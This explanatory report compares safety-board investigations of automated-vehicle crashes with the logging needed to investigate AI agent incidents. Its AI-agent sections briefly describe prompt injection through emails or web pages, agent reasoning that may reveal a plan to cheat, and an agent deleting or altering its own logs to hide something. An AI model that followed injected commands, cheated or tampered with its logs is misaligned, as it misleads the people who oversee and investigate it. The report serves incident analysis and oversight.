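# What autonomous vehicle crash investigations reveal about logging requirements for AI incidents

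## Background: crash recorders, crash investigators and AI agents

A crash investigation reconstructs how a collision happened from physical traces, witnesses and recorded data. When software was steering the car, investigators must establish what the system perceived, what it decided, who was in control and what the car then did. Tire marks and crushed metal help show how the car moved, but they are close to useless for establishing the rest. For this reason, Lange, Kelly and colleagues argued in 2017, in *Data Requirements for Post-Crash Analyses of Collisions Involving Collision Avoidance Technology Equipped*, that conventional reconstruction would not be enough for automated cars. If the software fails to detect an obstacle, that failure leaves no trace on the road. Investigators can discover it only if somebody chose to record the relevant data, kept the record and handed it over.

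The same problem now comes up with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by operating other software. When an agent deletes the wrong files or pays the wrong account, someone has to work out why from whatever records exist, but people have much less experience with what those records need to contain. Car crash investigations can supply some of that experience, because public bodies have spent about a decade documenting which data answered their questions about each crash and which data were missing.

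### Who is driving

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and US regulators have adopted them. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). The most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3.

*Partial automation* (Level 2), such as Ford's BlueCruise or Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed, but the human driver must watch the road and remains responsible. SAE (2021) wrote in a chart of the levels that a person using such a system is still driving "even if your feet are off the pedals". A system at Level 3 or above is called an *automated driving system* (ADS) and performs the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At Level 4, the level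 of a local driverless taxi, nobody has to be ready to take over, but the system works only within set limits. Level 5 has no such limits.

SAE assigns the level to the feature in use, not to the car. A driver can go from manual driving to cruise control to Level 2 and back within a few minutes, so investigators can't tell from a car's capabilities what it was doing at impact. SAE also assigns roles according to the feature's design rather than the person's behavior, so someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on "still has the role of driver". Investigators therefore need separate records of which mode was engaged and what the person was doing. They also need a separate record of automatic emergency braking, because SAE's levels exclude such momentary interventions.

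Asking the driver afterwards is a poor substitute for recorded data. People are bad at watching automation, and their attention drifts. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal body that investigates transport accidents, calls this automation complacency in its overview *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*. People also mistake which mode they are in. *NTSB Investigative Process for Crashes Involving Highly Automated Systems*, by NTSB staff members Poland and Bruce, gives the example of Asiana Flight 214, which hit a seawall at San Francisco in 2013 after the pilot flying had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. A driver with a similar misunderstanding would honestly give a wrong account of the crash.

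### Where the data sits

The oldest source is the *event data recorder* (EDR), a function, usually in the airbag control module, that saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The module already measures acceleration to determine when to fire the airbags. When the change in acceleration crosses a threshold, the *trigger*, the module saves its most recent measurements.

General Motors put an early crash recorder into a test fleet of 1,000 cars in 1973, but it did not record the seconds before a crash until some of its 1999 models. Lange and colleagues explain that GM chose five seconds because that was how much fitted into the existing unit's spare memory, a buffer that continually overwrites its oldest contents. Spare memory therefore set the original length of the *pre-event window*, the stretch of time before the trigger that a recorder preserves, and nobody had worked out how many seconds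 an investigator would need.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) cites a government estimate that 99.5% of model-year 2021 passenger vehicles had EDR capability. A typical EDR records speed, throttle, braking and seat-belt status, and investigators can read it with commercially available equipment. It can show that nobody braked, but US rules do not require it to record whether software was steering.

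For that, investigators have to turn to separate modules, where the maker has fitted them. The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, the electric SUV in the crashes that the NTSB examined, has two that matter here:

- The BlueCruise module records data from the driver-assistance systems. By design it also keeps images from the forward camera, covering two seconds before a crash and three seconds after.
- The driver-monitoring module works out where the driver is looking from a camera on the steering column. It saves five seconds before a crash and one second after, at five readings a second, plus a single photograph of the driver from two seconds before impact.

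The driver-monitoring module saves data only while BlueCruise is engaged, and only after the airbag module activates, the driver brakes suddenly, or automatic emergency braking activates. Police could read the Mach-E's airbag module without Ford's help, but Ford had to retrieve and decrypt the data from the other two. No federal rule required Ford to record any of the automation data.

*Telematics* is data that a vehicle sends wirelessly to its maker. One of Ford's programs takes a reading every second while a participating car is on a highway approved for hands-free driving, and periodically uploads the readings to Ford's servers. The readings cover a much longer period than a crash recorder's but are less frequent. Ford built the program to evaluate BlueCruise, and it doesn't record basic crash facts such as whether the airbags fired. Owners can opt out.

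Data already on a server is also safe from a vehicle fire. In 2014 a truck crossed a highway median in Orland, California, and hit a motorcoach, and both burned. Poland and Bruce write that the board never established why the truck driver had become unresponsive, and that the case led it to consider recorders that can survive a crash.

The last group of sources lies outside the car's own systems. Poland and Bruce list smartphones, tablets, surveillance cameras and medical devices. Onboard video can be even more useful. In a 2012 school bus crash in Port St. Lucie, Florida, it captured the driver and passengers before the impact, their movement during it, and the evacuation. Investigators can learn little from these sources about what driving software computed, but they can use them to check the manufacturer's account, because the material usually comes from someone else.

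### Who investigates, and for what

The NTSB investigates crashes to determine their probable cause and recommend changes, not to assign blame. It has about 400 people and has been separate from the Department of Transportation since 1974. It chooses which road crashes to investigate and favors those that involve new technology, among others. It cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, though Poland and Bruce reported in 2017 that more than 72% had been accepted over the previous five years. The U.S. Code lets it subpoena evidence and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoenas.

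The NTSB does much of its fact-finding through what it calls the *party system*. It invites organizations that are connected to the accident and have useful expertise to join the investigation as parties. For the 2024 crash of a Mach-E in San Antonio, it named the city's police department and Ford. The manufacturer therefore helps to investigate its own product. Its engineers sit in working groups under an NTSB chair and check the factual reports for accuracy. According to NTSB's *The Party System*, they take no part in the analysis, though the company may submit its own proposed findings. *The Party System* also bars anyone in a legal or litigation position from taking part. Each representative signs NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids parties to withhold relevant information.

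This gives the board access to people who know how the modules work, and it lets the company start fixing a problem early. But it also makes the board dependent on the company, because when a module is encrypted, investigators get only data that the company itself has decoded.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, looks for defects. It writes vehicle safety standards and can investigate and recall vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2025). Since 2021, versions of NHTSA's *Standing General Order* have required companies to report certain crashes involving driving automation, and the agency uses those reports to decide what to look into further. In its *Enforcement Guidance Bulletin* (2016), NHTSA took the position that a vulnerability in automated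 safety technology counts as a defect if it poses an unreasonable risk.

One crash rarely proves a defect of that sort. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it was investigating allegations that cars using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driving feature, had made maneuvers that may break traffic law. Such an investigation needs records in comparable form from many vehicles, including vehicles that did not crash.

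Police usually reach the wreck first, and they want to know whether someone committed a crime. In San Antonio, police removed the airbag module and read its data. After another Mach-E crash a week later, in Philadelphia, the driver faced a charge of homicide while driving under the influence, Newsday reported. A prosecution depends on what one person did, and the evidence has to withstand challenges from an opposing lawyer. It therefore needs a *chain of custody*, the documented history of who held, copied, opened or changed the evidence.

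Civil courts settle liability, which mostly means who pays. They have to do so without the board's conclusions, because the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* bars any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a suit for damages over the accident it covers. Facts gathered during the investigation may still end up in litigation, as the NTSB tells parties when they sign up. But a bereaved family that wants to dispute the cause has to argue from the underlying data, and may have to get that data from the company it is suing.

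### AI agents and their logs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines AI agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Most current agents consist of a language model and *scaffolding*, the ordinary code that passes instructions to the model, runs the tools it calls and feeds back the results.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a duplicate order of printer paper. The model receives the instruction as text. It generates reasoning text that two orders look alike and the later one must be the duplicate. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to the shop's system to cancel order 5512. The shop's system returns a result, such as a confirmation or a refusal, or the connection times out and nothing comes back. The agent bases its next step on that outcome.

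An *activity log* is the time-ordered record of an agent's inputs, outputs, reasoning text, tool calls and their results. The tool call is the *requested action*, and whatever the shop's system did is the *executed action*. After a timeout, the agent's log contains only the request, so one has to ask the shop whether the order still stands.

Ezell and colleagues want logs from every component, not just the model. In one of their examples, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the scaffolding showed it only some of the error messages. From the model's log alone, the failure would look like carelessness. They sort agents' errors into observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, which is close to the crash investigator's list. They note that these labels describe behavior and do not assume a human-like mind.

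As in a vehicle crash, investigators of an AI agent incident need to know who was in control. The agent may have acted on text from the user, from the developer's standing instructions, or from a stranger who hid commands in an email or a web page (a *prompt injection*). If the log doesn't distinguish these sources, investigators can't use it to determine whose instructions the agent followed.

An AI agent's reasoning text often gives investigators useful evidence that crash investigators never had. It can contain a false assumption or even an explicit plan to cheat. But Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action, so it is better treated as testimony than as a measurement.

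Two properties help readers trust a log. A *tamper-resistant* log is hard to alter or delete. A *tamper-evident* log lets a later reader detect alteration or deletion, just as a paper seal over a jar's lid shows that someone has opened the jar but doesn't stop them. A log can have either property without the other. Cryptography can make a log tamper-evident.

### What the comparison can bear

Car crashes and AI agent incidents pose the same basic problem: software took in information and acted on it, the company behind it holds most of the data, and outsiders need to know why things went wrong. Car crashes also have public investigation files, which contain recorder data and investigators' specific complaints about what was missing. Databases of AI incidents rely on press coverage and voluntary submissions, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and do not contain activity logs. Logging requirements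 drawn from the crash files are at least based on real investigations.

AI agent incidents differ from car crashes in two important ways. First, they are easier to miss. The jolt of a crash can trigger a recorder, and someone calls the police. When an agent leaks a customer list, weeks may pass before anyone notices, if anyone does, and the log may be gone by then. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Second, there is no reason to expect the decisive error to fall in the last few seconds before the incident, since the agent may have misread an instruction hours earlier.

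The other difference is that an agent with command-line access to the machine that stores its logs can delete or change them, perhaps in a clumsy attempt to free up disk space, perhaps to hide something. A car's driving software issues commands for steering, braking and speed, and rewriting the airbag module's memory is not part of its job. Crash investigators have had to worry about fire, modules that failed to save anything and data that only the manufacturer could read, but not about the car altering its own records.

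## Safety-board investigations: Tesla, Uber and Waymo

The NTSB has investigated only a few crashes involving driving automation, but its reports detail which records investigators had and what they could conclude from them. In some cases, the records let the board establish little more about the software than that it was on and did not brake. In one case, involving an Uber test car in Arizona, investigators could follow how the software interpreted a pedestrian almost from moment to moment.

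### Williston: a long log that only Tesla could read

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under a semitrailer that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), the board learned of the crash more than seven weeks later, when NHTSA opened a defect investigation. By then the truck was back in service. Its engine computer could record operating data, but some of the crash data was unavailable because somebody had moved the truck the day after the crash.

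The Model S had no event data recorder, and no rule required one. While the car was on, a control unit continually recorded speed, steering angle, pedal positions, the state of the automation and the distance to any vehicle ahead on a removable memory card. The card typically kept data from the car's entire life. The car periodically uploaded new data to Tesla, so data recorded since the last upload existed only on the card. Tesla gave the board 53 variables covering the 42 hours before the crash.

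Continuous recording mattered in this crash. The airbags did not deploy when the car went under the trailer, most likely because it lost so little speed. They deployed 8.4 seconds later, when it hit a utility pole. A recorder triggered by the airbags to save the previous five seconds would have captured part of the car's run off the road but missed the collision that killed the driver.

Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. It monitored the driver by measuring torque, or twisting force, on the steering wheel, which it detected seven times for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings to hold the wheel and followed six of them with a chime. The driver set the cruising speed to 74 mph, on a road with a 65 mph limit, 1 minute 51 seconds before impact and did not steer, brake or make any other input after that.

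This was enough to establish which mode the car was in and that the driver did not react. The board could not determine why he was inattentive. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where someone is looking, and the crash had damaged his phone and one of his laptops too badly for investigators to rule out that he was using them.

The record of the software's behavior was also incomplete. The data contained no sign that the automation had identified the truck, and the camera images on the card came from an unrelated earlier event. Investigators inferred that the system had missed the truck because it did not slow the car, warn the driver or brake. This inference is safe because Autopilot could not detect crossing traffic. If the system had been less well understood, the same missing data would have fitted several explanations.

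No commercially available tool could read the card, so investigators depended on Tesla and its proprietary software to retrieve and interpret the data. The board concluded that nobody could analyze or verify such data without the manufacturer. Tesla could not supply the car's route, so investigators worked it out from the starting point, the few roads available, and the car's speeds and turns. Fortune (2018) pointed out that airplane recorders, by contrast, hold their data in a format that investigators can easily access.

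### Mountain View and the other Tesla crashes

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot left its lane on a highway in Mountain View, California, and entered the paved wedge between the main road and an exit. It hit the barrier at the far end at about 71 mph, and the driver died. The car burned, but investigators still obtained its data, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation*. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party to the investigation that April amid a dispute over releasing data.

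GlobalSpec's *Tesla crash* describes the last ten seconds before impact, which the board reconstructed from Tesla's log. The driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, and at first the car was following another vehicle about 83 feet ahead. About 5.9 seconds before impact, and roughly 560 feet from the barrier, Autopilot began steering left toward the gore. It detected no hands on the wheel then or at any time before the impact. The car averaged about 65 mph over those 560 feet but hit the barrier at 71 mph, so it must have been speeding up as it approached.

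How attentive the driver appears depends on how much of the log one reads. The system detected his hands on the wheel for 34 of the last 60 seconds but not in the final six, according to ISHN's *Driver mystery behind Tesla crash*, which drew on the preliminary report. The warnings to hold the wheel came more than 15 minutes before the crash. Over the entire final stretch on Autopilot, the system detected no torque 34.4% of the time, according to GlobalSpec's *Why did a Tesla veer left before a fatal crash?* A recording of the last five seconds would have shown only that the system did not detect his hands.

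The vehicle data showed that Autopilot had steered the car into the gore and that the driver had not corrected it. The board needed data from his phone to explain why he hadn't. It attributed his inaction to overreliance on Autopilot and to distraction "likely from a cell phone game application". The word "likely" seems right, because a phone can show that a game was active, but the car had no record of where the driver was looking.

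Some of the most useful evidence came from earlier trips. ABC7 News reported the board's finding that the car had steered toward the same spot before and that the driver had taken over to stay in his lane. His family had already raised some of these concerns. A recorder that saves data only in a crash would have kept nothing from those trips, because the driver prevented a crash each time. ISHN's *Tesla crash investigation yields 9 NTSB safety recommendations* lists the need for recording requirements among the seven safety issues the board identified. The NTSB's 2026 report on two Ford crashes still listed the lack of such requirements as a problem.

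In Culver City, California, in 2018, a Model S accelerated after the car in front changed lanes, then hit the back of a stopped fire truck. The driver's statement and the downloaded data both indicated that driver assistance was in use, according to the NTSB's *Factual Report of Investigation* (2019). TechYes' *Tesla autopilot crash culver city 2018 ntsb report* relays figures from the investigation showing that Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes and 4 seconds and had detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds of that time.

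The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a March 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in which a Tesla Model 3 hit a semitrailer crossing the highway, in circumstances very close to Williston's. By then the board could get data from event data recorders in Tesla crashes, but it still had much the same problem. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, the board's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee that the recorders held nothing on whether the automation was active. The NTSB (2021) added in a letter to regulators that they held nothing on object detection or classification either. Investigators again relied on Tesla's proprietary data, data of a kind that many other vehicles with automation do not have.

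A recent case shows that even a record of which mode was on can mislead. In June 2026 a Model 3 left a street in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house and killed a woman inside. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on (Fortune, 2026). He had engaged it, but according to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), he then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and the car was going faster than 70 mph when it crashed. A log that recorded only whether the automation was on would have supported his account, because without the pedal data it would not have shown who was controlling the speed.

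### Tempe: a record of what the software computed

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV to which Uber had added its own experimental ADS, and an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise. Uber gave investigators data from the car's entire 39 minutes on public roads. The data covered what the system detected, how it classified each object, where it predicted the object would go, and which actions it planned and executed. At the board's request, Uber also played back the sensor data from the moments before the crash.

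The software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It then classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It predicted an object's path from the typical goal of that class and the object's *tracking history*, meaning its previous positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary.

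The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what happened next. Radar made the first detection, and the later classifications came from lidar:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Tracking history or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path | First detection |
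| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary | New object, no history |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | New class, no history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left | Same class, history in use |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and next lane | History lost at each switch |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New class, no history |
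| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left | Same class, history in use |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | No history; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Plan no longer possible; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plan to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

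The word "pedestrian" never appears in the table. Uber's system was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A sequence of past positions would have shown that Herzberg was crossing the road, but the software kept discarding them. For about four seconds, it predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane like a car or a cyclist.

The suppressed braking was also part of the design. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that called for braking harder than 7 meters per second squared, about 0.7 g, or for a very abrupt change in braking. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it didn't alert the operator when that second began. Uber said it was worried that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. If the danger remained after that second, the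 car would brake up to its permitted limit only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, which is what it set out to do in Tempe.

Even with this log, a slight communication delay left investigators unable to tell whether the car had begun the requested gradual slowdown before the operator took the wheel.

The record of what the software perceived and decided changed the explanation of the crash. The preliminary report of May 2018, as Streetsblog USA's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) summarized it, focused on the final moments. The system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking under computer control. On that account, the obvious remedy was to re-enable it. The final report put the moment at 1.2 seconds before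 impact and traced the failure back to the first detection, more than four seconds earlier. The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not work out where she was going until the braking needed exceeded the limits Uber had set.

In Williston, the car did not brake, and investigators had no record of its software identifying the truck. In Tempe, they could rule out a sensor failure and identify two design faults, one in prediction and one in braking. Uber then changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after a reclassification, allow for people crossing mid-block, and stop suppressing braking. It simulated the crash with the new version and reported that the car would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber was testing its own fix, but such a specific test requires a record of what the old version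 did.

The board still named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators as contributing factors. It based its finding about the operator on records other than the log. She told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been attending to the test system's tablet, which displayed the route and let her flag unusual events. The tablet's log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes. An inward-facing camera had filmed her placing a phone at the bottom of the center console before the drive, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward that spot.

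The camera could not see the phone. Police got records from the streaming services, which had no part in building or running the car. The records showed that her account had played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m.

The forward-facing video is darker than the street was, and it would have misled anyone who relied on it alone. Herzberg becomes visible in it about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. When police tested visibility at the site under the same lighting, an officer in the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. According to the sensor data, the car was 350 feet from her when it first detected her, and investigators found that the operator would have had a clear view of her from there.

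Investigators could check some of Uber's data against a second source. Volvo's modules had saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data around the impact, and their readings of the car's motion matched Uber's. Investigators could not check the classifications this way, because only Uber's system recorded them. The Volvo module that logs driver-assistance activity had recorded none, because Uber's software switched off Volvo's driver-assistance systems whenever it was driving.

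Uber made automated driving partly conditional on recording, since a data-recording fault could make the system hand control back to the operator. It kept much poorer records of how it supervised its operators. Managers said they spot-checked the inward-facing video, but they kept a record only when they found an infraction, so Uber could not document how often they checked. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

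### Waymo and the Austin school buses

In Austin, Texas, driverless Waymo taxis have repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, which state law forbids. The school district had counted about two dozen cases by January 2026, none involving a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). There was therefore no impact to trigger a crash recorder or bring the police, and the district reported the incidents itself.

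*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026) gives preliminary findings on one of them, from January 12. The bus had several outside cameras, including some on its stop arms to photograph passing vehicles. The board established from video evidence that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then drove past the bus. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the car from a distance. The agent, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed. The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out.

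Video alone would have shown a self-driving car that stopped correctly and then set off again for no visible reason. The prompt and the reply, which presumably came from Waymo's records, explain why it set off. They also make it harder to say who was in control, because the software detected that the vehicle might be a school bus and requested help, a person in another state gave the wrong answer, and the software acted on it.

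The preliminary report leaves out what the agent could see, how long the agent took to reply and how the car's own software had classified the bus. Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the agent misread a clear image or had a poor one. The board has not yet determined a probable cause. In December 2025, a month before this incident, Waymo notified NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The board is now also investigating an incident from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

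Remote staff were also involved after a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, causing minor injuries. The NTSB again used video to establish how the car moved. According to its preliminary report, a remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to pull over to the curb. To explain why the car moved after the collision, an investigator needs the agent's instructions as well as the vehicle's data.

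### A few crashes, examined closely

These findings all come from a small number of cases. Between May 2016 and March 2019, the NTSB investigated four crashes involving partial automation, the Tempe crash, and a minor crash of a driverless shuttle in Las Vegas. NHTSA has investigated more crashes. Emirates 24/7's *US opens probe of fatal Tesla Model 3 crash into Texas home* reports that since 2016 the agency has opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes in which it suspected that driver assistance was in use. About two dozen people died in those crashes.

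The NTSB found a distracted driver or operator in Tempe and in all four of the partial-automation crashes. This is good evidence that distraction can defeat a system that depends on human supervision, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The board chooses which crashes to investigate, and when an attentive driver takes over in time, as the Mountain View driver did on earlier trips, there is usually no crash.

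Estimating a rate also requires knowing how much people use the systems. After Williston, the board concluded that nobody could judge the systems' effect on safety without reliable figures for the miles driven with them on, and it asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles. The board had more usage data in the Tempe investigation. Uber's test cars had traveled the route about 50,000 times, and company records listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode across the fleet since September 2016. In 33 of them, another vehicle had run into the Uber car.

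## One investigation in detail: the two Ford crashes of 2024

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on drove into stationary cars at highway speed, eight days apart. Both Fords had the same recorders and software version, but investigators got far more data from one than from the other. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) presents that data module by module, which lets readers trace most of its findings and gaps to a particular recorder.

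The first crash happened in San Antonio, Texas, at 9:48 p.m. on February 24. The Ford was going 74.7 mph in the center lane of Interstate 10, where the limit was 70, when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the lane. The Honda's driver died. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, the other Ford was going about 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius, and the drivers of both stopped cars died. In each case, another driver had swerved around the stationary vehicles shortly before.

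In both crashes, neither the car nor the driver braked or swerved. The design partly explains why the cars did not brake. Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving, because Ford was worried about cars braking for signs and overpasses. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, does cover stationary vehicles, but it needs high confidence from the camera and radar together. Ford told the board that it did not expect current systems to reach that level at night and at such speeds.

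That left investigators asking whether the sensors in these two crashes detected the stopped car, whether a warning sounded, and what the driver was doing. Each Ford had five sources that might help: three modules in the car and two telematics programs, which the NTSB calls Telematic One and Telematic Two.

| Recorder | Window and sampling rate | Trigger | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
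| Airbag module | 5 s before the crash; 10 readings a second for acceleration and steering, 5 for speed and pedals | Change in acceleration beyond a threshold | Captured speed, no braking, no evasive steering. Missed whether BlueCruise was on | The same data and the same gap |
| Driver-monitoring module | 5 s before and 1 s after, 5 readings a second; one photograph | Airbag module activates, driver brakes suddenly, or emergency braking engages; only with BlueCruise on | Captured glances between screen and road. Missed anything earlier | Captured a gaze toward the windshield and an object in the driver's hand. Missed what she was looking at |
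| BlueCruise module | 2 s before and 3.8 s after, 5 readings a second; six road images, one a second | Conditions that include airbag module activation and emergency braking | Nothing | Captured detections and system status; last 2.8 s invalid. Missed when the car ahead changed lanes |
| Telematic One | Continuous, 1 reading a second | Driving on a highway approved for hands-free use | About 10 minutes, ending 5 min 30 s before the crash | Nothing from the trip |
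| Telematic Two | No fixed rate | A change in driver-monitoring status, such as an alert | From about 25 minutes to 6 s before; two alerts. Missed where he was looking | From about 16 minutes to 23 s before; one alert. Missed the final approach |

### San Antonio: the driver's glances and an empty module

The driver-monitoring module produced the most useful evidence from San Antonio. In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the center screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2, for a total of 1 second on the road. An earlier passage of the same report puts the three road glances at no more than 0.4 seconds combined, which does not fit this sequence. That figure was most likely the longest single glance, which is how the analysis uses it.

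Ford's software classified this driver as attentive for the whole five seconds, with medium to high confidence. It classified a driver as distracted only after they had looked away for more than five seconds without a break, and looking at the road for 0.2 seconds restarted the count. If the module had stored only the classifications, the log would have supported the driver's statement to Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road". Investigators could reject the classification because the module had also stored the direction of his gaze at each reading.

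The photograph is much harder to interpret without the gaze data. It shows the driver two seconds before impact with his head turned slightly to the right, his left eye apparently closed and his right eye half open, so he could appear to be falling asleep. According to the gaze data, he was looking at the center screen at that moment. He had told police that he was following directions to a charging station, and the board found no evidence of fatigue.

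Telematic Two covered an earlier period and contained two alerts telling the driver to look at the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each alert combined a chime with a message on the instrument panel. The chime normally comes after 5 seconds of looking away, but if the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the system first shows only the message and adds the chime 3 seconds later. The telematics data did not record which had happened. The NTSB therefore counted each alert as 5 to 8 seconds of looking away and added the 4 seconds from the module, for a total of 14 to 20 seconds.

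The board places that total in the last 30 seconds before the crash, but it covers 34 to 37 seconds, because an alert at 29 seconds follows a glance that began at least 5 seconds earlier. The conclusion that he had been looking away for much of that time still holds. Investigators were lucky to have the Telematic Two data, since Ford collects it from a limited number of randomly selected cars.

When Ford representatives spoke to the driver about two weeks after the crash, he did not recall receiving any alerts.

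The BlueCruise module should have shown what the car's sensors had picked up, but it had recorded nothing about the crash. The board therefore could not get from it the detections and their confidence levels, whether the system had classified the Honda as moving or stationary, the status of the collision warning, or any of the six images of the road.

Ford suggested that the module might have suddenly lost the electrical power it needed to save data. However, police body-camera footage shows the Ford's hazard lights flashing after the crash, so the car still had power. This does not quite rule out Ford's explanation, since a damaged connection could cut off one module while the lights kept working. But the report contains no evidence of such damage, and the board could not determine why the module had failed.

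### Philadelphia: two seconds of detections

In the Philadelphia crash, the BlueCruise module worked. Its main output combined the camera and radar results, and the NTSB published each reading. Confidence is scored from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Vehicle detected ahead | Confidence | Collision warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 71.1 | Moving, 233 ft ahead, 15 ft to the right | 0 | None |
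| 1.8 | 71.0 | Moving, 233 ft ahead, 16 ft to the right | 0 | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | 70.7 to 71.5 | No vehicle | 0 | None |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | Stationary, 49 ft ahead, 1.5 ft to the left | 0 | None |
| 0.2 | 72.0 | Stationary, 26 ft ahead, 2.4 ft to the left | 0 | None |
| 0 | 72.3 | Stationary, at the point of impact | 0 | Requested |

The board inferred from distances that the moving vehicle in the first two rows was probably a Hyundai Genesis, whose driver had just swerved around the stopped cars. Two seconds before impact, the Ford was about 209 feet from the Elantra, so an object 233 feet ahead and 15 feet to the right was in the center lane, just beyond the Elantra. Tire marks from the Genesis ran through the same area. The module also recorded a time to collision of 7.3 seconds, which implies that the Ford was closing the gap at about 22 mph and the Genesis was traveling at about 49 mph.

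For the next six readings the module reported no vehicle, while the Ford went from roughly 165 feet to roughly 60 feet from the Elantra. When the system detects nothing, it fills the vehicle-type field in the raw data with "moving" by default, so anyone who read that field alone would think a moving car was ahead for that whole second.

The Elantra first appears in the data 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0. The forward camera had not registered a threat, so the board thought the detection most likely came from radar. Radar easily mistakes fixed objects such as overpasses for hazards, which would explain why the system did not brake on that signal. The board had to infer the source of the detection from the combined result and the camera's status, because the published data has no separate reading for radar.

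One second before impact, the module was reporting no vehicle, but the road image it saved at that moment shows a car about 100 feet ahead with what looks like a person beside it. The camera therefore had a view of the Elantra, and the problem lay in how the software processed that view. Investigators could learn this from the six saved road images but not from the detection data.

The images measured only 120 by 160 pixels, and investigators could not tell whether the Elantra's side lights were on or just reflecting the Ford's headlights. The Ford's photograph of its own driver had about 64 times as many pixels.

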